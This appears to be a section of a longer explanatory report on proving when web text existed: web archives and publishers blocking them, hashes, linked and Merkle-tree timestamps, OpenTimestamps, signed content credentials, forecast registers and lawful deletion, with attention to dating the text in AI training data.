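Graham called the publishers' concerns "understandable, but unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). The archive limits how fast anyone can download pages, filters and monitors its traffic, and responds to new scraping patterns. It also works with the internet company Cloudflare to monitor automated visitors. Its terms permit use only for research and scholarship.

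No publisher has told Nieman Lab that an AI company has taken its articles from the Wayback Machine, and The Guardian said it was acting as a precaution. This gives Graham's side only limited support, because a newspaper can see only who visits its own servers and would have trouble detecting such copying even if it were common. The archive is much better placed to know, but outsiders have to rely on its word.

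The archive's measures against AI scraping may also make it harder for researchers to get the evidence they need to date the text in a training corpus. A program that compares thousands of captures to find silent edits behaves much like one that collects training data, so a limit on bulk downloads slows both.

An anonymous Techdirt reader suggested a compromise in which publishers would give the archive a private feed of their articles under an embargo. The archive would then hold dated copies without making them available to AI companies. Until the embargo ended, the public would have to trust the archive about what the copies contained, unless it published hashes of them when the embargo began.

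No newer count than May's appears to have come out by early December 2026. The Internet Archive is also training newsrooms to preserve their own work. According to Techdirt's *Wayback machine stories*, the first group had 33 news outlets, and the programme aims to reach 300 by the end of 2027. This will save articles that would otherwise vanish. It is less useful for checking whether a newspaper has changed a story, because third-party copies are better for that than the publisher's own (Fortune, 2026).

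The American online magazine Salon, which allowed web archiving, announced on 5 November 2026 that it was closing after 31 years. The Wayback Machine has more than 250,000 of its articles, according to *Salon's closure and its 250,000 articles in the Wayback Machine* (2026), and readers can now search them by writer and year. At the end of November, it was unclear how long the articles would stay on Salon's own site. If a local newspaper that has excluded the archive closes, there may be no public copy left to check.

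### Ranking the evidence

The table below ranks four kinds of evidence that a passage was on a page by a certain date, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it protects against | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A screenshot, or the publisher's own old copy | Honest mistakes of memory | Its owner could have altered it or given it a false date |
| A capture in one outside archive | Later edits by the publisher | The archive could have altered the copy, or its replay could mix dates |
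| Captures that several archives made independently | Errors and alterations by any one archive | The publisher could have sent every crawler the same misleading page |
| A capture, plus a hash of the stored file recorded elsewhere at the time | Any later change to the file, including by the archive | The file could have been misleading from the start |

Checking a second archive greatly reduces the chance of error, but checking more helps much less. Suppose each archive's copy is independently wrong 1% of the time, and the publisher sends every crawler the same misleading page 0.2% of the time. A single copy is then wrong about 1.2% of the time. The chance that every copy is wrong falls to 0.21% with two archives and only to 0.20% with three, because additional archives can't correct what the publisher sent.

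Matching captures in several archives are independent evidence only if each archive fetched the page from the publisher. Nelson shows how this can fail. He saved a tweet in the Wayback Machine in 2018. In 2019 he had archive.today copy the Wayback Machine's version, perma.cc copy archive.today's, and the Wayback Machine copy perma.cc's. Each step lost some of the content. Of the four captures in three archives, only the first came from Twitter, so an error in it could have passed to all the others. Archive.today recorded both the 2018 capture time and its own from 2019, so a reader can tell that its version was copied from an earlier capture.

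Copying another archive's display of a page is still a useful way to check whether that archive has altered it, and the editors did this with archive.today. Nelson would prefer archives to exchange their original files, so that each could replay the same capture, but he thinks this is unlikely. He wants a standard way for archives to record one another's replay, which could also clear an archive wrongly accused of altering a page.

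A hash depends less on archives' cooperation. It has to be computed from the stored file, because the displayed page can change when the replay software does. Someone other than the archivist also has to keep it. A hash recorded in 2021 would have exposed any later change to an archive.today file, but one first recorded in 2026 could expose only changes made after that. The best evidence combines hashes with independent captures, because each makes up for the other's weaknesses.

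The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* says that courts cite the Internet Archive, and the talk on archive attacks says that Supreme Court judges use web archives to preserve online evidence. A capture time may need supporting evidence, as it did for the archived copy of Satoshi's key in the English case against Craig Wright. Lerner and colleagues recommend that anyone relying on an archived page for something important ask an expert to check it for inconsistencies.

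Someone who publishes a forecast can obtain most of this evidence with very little effort. On the day of publication, they can submit the page to two archives that each fetch it directly, check that the forecast is in the text of both copies, and note the capture times. Anyone else can do the same for a forecast they expect to argue about later, as long as they do it before the outcome is known.

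## Cryptographic timestamps and public version records

A web archive can alter its own captures, as archive.today did. A cryptographic timestamp lets a reader check that a file existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since, even if whoever kept the file is dishonest.

### Hashes

A hash, the short fingerprint described earlier, has the same length however long the file is (32 bytes for SHA-256). Some files must therefore share a hash, but with a good hash function it is practically impossible to find two that do, or to write a file that matches a hash chosen beforehand.

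A file's hash therefore can't be older than the file. Suppose a newspaper printed the hash of the museum's page in March 2022. If the museum later produces a file with that hash, and the file says that the east pier will fail first, someone wrote that sentence at least 15 months before the closure.

Because a hash doesn't reveal the text, an author can fix the date of a forecast without publishing it. But if the forecast is very short, such as "yes" or "no", anyone can hash the possible answers and see which one matches. The author can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it and keeping the number secret until revealing the forecast.

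### An authority's signature

A hash is useful for dating only if readers can trust the date attached to it. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, begin with a service that stores a copy of every document and notes when it arrived. Such a service could read its clients' secrets, run out of storage or lose the copies. In their improved version, clients send only a hash. The service adds the time and a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The client keeps the signed record.

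The internet standard RFC 3161, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), works in much the same way. It requires the authority to use a reliable clock and to leave the requester's name out of the signed token.

Readers still have to trust the authority not to sign false dates and to keep its key secret. A thief with the key could sign tokens for any past date, so according to the standard, nobody can then trust any token signed with it, even a genuine one. As safeguards, Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, or that the client get tokens from two authorities.

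### Linked timestamps

Haber and Stornetta wanted a service that couldn't lie about the time even if it tried. Their solution links each certificate to the one before. Certificate number n contains:

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ; Lₙ)

Here t is the time, id identifies the client and y is the hash of the client's document. The link L contains details of the previous request:

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

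Each link includes a hash of the previous link, so it depends on all the earlier ones. The service signs the certificate and later tells the client the identity of the next requester.

If the service tried to pass off a document written today as number 500, from last March, the forgery wouldn't match certificate 501, which contains the hash of the real document 500. Another client already has a copy of that certificate. The service also can't issue a certificate for next month, because the certificate would have to include hashes that nobody has submitted yet. It could still invent a chain of false certificates long enough that a suspicious reader gives up before reaching an honest client.

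The scheme also fails if the clients lose their certificates. In a second version, each certificate links to the previous k requests, so a reader can check a stamp with any one of the next k clients.

Publishing a hash from the chain makes it much harder to pass off a false chain as genuine. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995. Photographs from 2018 show its current hash printed in the New York Times. To change the record, a forger would have to replace copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world.

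Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme with no central service, in which the document's hash determines which k clients must sign as witnesses. If a fraction ε of the clients are dishonest, a forger needs about ε⁻ᵏ attempts to find a hash that selects only dishonest ones. With 10% dishonest and 20 witnesses, that is about 10²⁰ attempts. The drawback is that the chosen clients must be available to sign immediately.

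### One hash for a million pages

A newspaper has no room for a million hashes a day. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, solve this with a structure now known as a Merkle tree, after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. For four pages with hashes h₁ to h₄, the service calculates:

a = H(h₁, h₂)
b = H(h₃, h₄)
root = H(a, b)

It publishes only the root. To prove that page 3 was in the tree, its owner supplies the page, h₄ and a. A reader hashes the page to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get b, combines a with b, and compares the result with the published root. If even one character of the page has changed, the result won't match the root.

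Each doubling of the number of pages adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the proof for each page in a set of a million needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. It also needs one bit per hash to show whether that hash goes on the left or the right.

### Stamps in the Bitcoin blockchain

OpenTimestamps, a free system that the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd released in 2016, timestamps files using Bitcoin's public record of transactions. Computers on the Bitcoin network add a block of transactions to this record about every ten minutes. Each block begins with an 80-byte header containing the time, the root of a Merkle tree of the transactions and the hash of the previous header. Finding a valid header takes an enormous number of guesses. Someone who wanted to change an old block would have to repeat that work for it and every later block, faster than the rest of the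 network adds new ones.

OpenTimestamps combines its users' hashes into a tree and puts the root in a Bitcoin transaction. The proof for a file is the list of steps from its hash to a block header. Todd considers the header's time very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly accurate to within a day.

Users rely on the hash functions in the proof and on nobody controlling enough computing power to rewrite the blockchain, but they don't have to trust a company's signature. A server returns a provisional proof within about a second and completes it once Bitcoin has confirmed the transaction, usually a few hours later. The server can't forge a stamp, but if it shuts down before the user downloads the complete proof, the proof may be lost. Gwern's *Easy Cryptographic Timestamping of Files* originally recommended OriginStamp, a service that has since closed.

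### When a hash function fails

Haber and Stornetta foresaw that a broken hash function would cast doubt on every timestamp made with it. A document's owner can avoid this by stamping the document again with a newer function before the old one is broken. In 1991 they suggested stamping only the old certificate. But the certificate contains the document's old hash, so if someone later finds a second document with the same hash, the renewed certificate fits both. Bayer and colleagues corrected this a year later by having the owner stamp the document and the certificate together.

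SHA-1, an older hash function, is partly broken because researchers can now create two files with the same hash. Gwern concludes that SHA-1 timestamps prove less than they used to. Todd, in *How OpenTimestamps 'Carbon Dated' (almost) The Entire Internet With One Bitcoin Transaction*, argues that they are still good enough for dating, because a forger has to make both files at the same time. Both files would then be as old as the stamp says. But the forger could decide years later which file to show, so Gwern's caution is justified when the person who made the file also benefits from its date.

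### What a timestamp proves

A valid timestamp proves that specific bytes existed by the stated time. In the capture rule, that time is a reliable value for c, the latest possible date of writing.

A cryptographic timestamp doesn't show who wrote the bytes, because anyone can stamp a copy of someone else's work. It also doesn't show that the content is true or that anyone else could read it. Todd gives the example of a cryptocurrency whose creators spend two years stamping material that the public never sees, then present it as the history of an established project.

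The text may also be much older than its stamp. Haber and Stornetta say a stamp should generally count only as evidence that a document has not been backdated. To show that a file is no older than a certain date, the author can include something nobody could have predicted, such as the hash of the latest Bitcoin block. This method has the same limit as the event rule, because the file may also contain paragraphs written years earlier.

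As with archive captures, nobody can make a stamp retroactively. One made today would prove only that the museum's page existed by December 2026.

The stamp also covers exact bytes, which causes problems for web pages. A script that Gwern published stamped only the main file of a downloaded page, leaving out images and other files that could change what a reader sees. Extracting the text from a stamped page produces different bytes with a different hash, so a developer who wants to use the stamp as evidence for a training document has to keep the original file and be able to repeat the extraction.

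Stamping works best when it is done routinely, before anyone knows which documents will matter. Haber and Stornetta give the example of a company that stamps all its files every day. If some later turn out to be incriminating, the company can no longer change them unnoticed. If Dominic Cummings's blog host had stamped every post in 2019, it would have had a dated record of what he wrote about pandemics before he had any reason to add a passage on coronaviruses.

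### Stamping every possible answer

A genuine timestamp can support a false claim of foresight. Ten coin tosses have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible results. Someone can write a separate prediction for each, timestamp them all before the tosses, and afterwards publish only the one that came true. Its date and wording are authentic, but the other 1,023 predictions stay hidden.

This trick takes almost no extra work, because one tree covers all the predictions. The proof for the correct prediction needs only ten hashes, or 320 bytes. The proof's length doesn't reveal the trick, because a shared service puts many people's files in the same tree.

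In the earlier formula for judging a prescient passage, e was the chance that the passage would be there without any foresight. Here e is 1, so the correct prediction should not change a reader's opinion of the forecaster. The same trick works with far fewer versions. Todd describes a dispute over whether a colleague said X or Y in an online chat. Anyone who knew in advance that the difference would matter could have timestamped two conflicting logs.

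The remedy is to register every forecast publicly in advance. A register would number each forecaster's entries and publish the question, the probability and the date on which the outcome will be known. A forecaster who needs secrecy could register a hash of the forecast instead, but would have to reveal the text by a fixed deadline. Any forecast not revealed by then would get the worst possible Brier score, 1. If the coin forecaster registered all 1,024 predictions at 100% confidence, the average score would be 1,023/1,024, or about 0.999.

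Registration doesn't stop one person from using 1,024 names. The register could verify identities, but that would exclude people with good reasons to remain anonymous. Readers can also ignore the success that made a name famous and judge only the forecasts registered after it. A lucky name has a 1 in 1,024 chance of predicting the next ten tosses as well.

Live tournaments such as Metaculus's FutureEval already collect forecasts before the outcomes are known. Independent forecasters could follow Haber and Stornetta's suggestion of timestamping a daily log of documents, which would let readers tell if an entry was missing. A forecaster could still keep a second log in secret, so they would have to announce at the start which log counts.

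### Records that publishers keep

Most readers who want an earlier version of a text rely on the publisher's own records.

| Record | Who can rewrite it | How an outsider could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia revision history | Administrators can hide revisions, and the site's operator controls the database | By comparing it with a copy downloaded earlier |
| Git, a version control system | The owner can replace the whole history and choose the dates | By comparing it with an earlier copy or a stamped version ID |
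| Preprint versions | The server's operator can replace a stored file or its date | By comparing it with a copy or hash that someone else kept |
| Signed content credentials | The signer can change the content and sign it again | By checking for a trusted timestamp on the signature |

Git gives each saved version, or commit, an ID that is a hash of its contents and of the previous commit's ID. Changing an old file therefore changes every later ID, which makes the edit easier to detect. Gwern describes how to timestamp each new ID automatically, which shows that everything in the repository existed by that time. To prove the date of one file, the owner may have to disclose the whole repository, so Gwern also suggests timestamping important files separately.

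A public append-only log can reveal whether the operator of any of these systems has rewritten old entries. The operator adds the hash of each new version to a Merkle tree and publishes the root, say once a day. If the operator later changes or deletes an old entry, the tree no longer produces the roots that outsiders saved. A short proof can also show that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, with any new ones at the end.

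The log can't prevent a change, and it doesn't show what changed unless someone has kept both versions. A dishonest operator could also show different logs to different readers. Readers can catch this by comparing roots, or the operator can publish the roots where everyone sees the same thing, such as in a newspaper or on the Bitcoin blockchain.

For the AI safety frameworks that Zhu studied, a daily log would have shown when a company replaced a file under the same version label. A reader could also hash the live file and look for the hash in the log. If the hash was missing, the company would have changed the file without recording the change.

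### Signed credentials for text

C2PA's *Content Credentials* is an industry standard for attaching to a file a signed statement about its origin and editing. Trust in the statement depends on who signed it. The statement can also carry a timestamp from an outside authority. A C2PA (2025) white paper describes separate lists of trusted signers and timestamp authorities.

Timestamped signatures could help expose silent edits. If a museum added a sentence in 2023 to a page from 2017 and signed the page again, an honest timestamping authority wouldn't date the new signature 2017. But if the museum's software signed the page after every change to a site menu, a new date would be little evidence that the text had changed.

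Credentials are harder to attach to text than to photographs. According to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 of the C2PA standard has one method for HTML, another for structured text such as source code, and a third for plain text, which hides the credential in invisible characters. The standard allows the plain-text method only where nothing else is feasible, according to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another program for that method.

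Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, object that the invisible characters violate the rules of Unicode, the standard for encoding text. For training data, the bigger problem is that credentials may not survive processing. The HTML method puts the credential, or a link to it, in the page code, which developers usually discard. Cleaning software may also remove the invisible characters. Paquin (2025), in *Where are you from*, notes that people can strip credentials deliberately too, so a missing credential proves little.

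### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Recent adoption has mostly concerned marks that show whether AI made something, rather than when it was written. The EU's AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text and media. According to Daily Maverick (2026), Anthropic says that new Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 will support such marking. These marks could identify an AI-written addition to an old page, but not the date of the addition.

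Signed credentials are still at an early stage on ordinary websites. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a British government trial in October 2026. In November, the credentials module for the website software Drupal was still an alpha version for media files, according to TheDropTimes' *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* (2026).

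Credentials can also expose people's identities. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a filmmaker wants to pass footage to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. A plain timestamp avoids this risk because it doesn't need to identify anyone.

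OpenTimestamps has dozens of corporate users, according to a presentation at the SFSCON 2025 software conference. It is unclear how many of them timestamp published text, or how many training datasets have timestamps. Klimin's 2026 news dataset comes with hashes of its files, and timestamping those hashes would date the whole release.

The largest relevant example dates from 2017, when Todd's team stamped about 750 million files in the Internet Archive, including stored web crawls. Much of the crawl data isn't public, so outsiders can't check those stamps. Each stamp also covers a whole crawl file, so dating one page requires the entire file. *Timestamping through the Singularity* describes a smaller private effort to preserve a record of human writing from before AI could falsify it. Its author stamped the index files for collections of about 90 million journal articles and 7 million books,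 though someone still has to preserve the texts themselves.

Cost is not the main obstacle to timestamping. Todd estimated that a separate Bitcoin transaction for every Internet Archive file would cost $116 million, but one transaction covered them all, and small donations paid for it. Gwern estimated in 2015 that one transaction a day would cost less than $20 a year. If the 9.8 billion documents left after Olmo 3's duplicate removal were timestamped together, each document's proof would need 34 hashes, or 1,088 bytes. The developers could store only the documents' hashes and calculate proofs on request. Keeping the original pages would take far more space.

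### Lawful deletion

A permanent record can conflict with the law. European data protection law gives people a right to have personal data deleted in some circumstances, and a court may order a publisher to remove a false accusation. In such cases, the operator of a log that stored full texts would have to break either the law or a promise never to delete anything.

A log of hashes avoids much of this conflict. The publisher can delete a page and leave its hash in the log, and the proofs for all the other pages still work. Nobody can then check the deleted page unless a lawful copy exists elsewhere. Git is less convenient because removing a file from the history changes the ID of every later commit. Timestamps made for the old IDs don't match the new ones.

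The hash that remains after a text is deleted can reveal what the text said. If the text was a phone number, someone could hash every possible phone number until one matched. The publisher can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each text before hashing it, provided that the random number is deleted along with the text. Whether the remaining hash still counts as personal data is a legal question.

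Forecasters could also use deletion to hide their failures. A register can reduce this risk by keeping the entry's number and date and a note that someone had the text removed. If the forecast had already been scored, the register could keep the score too.
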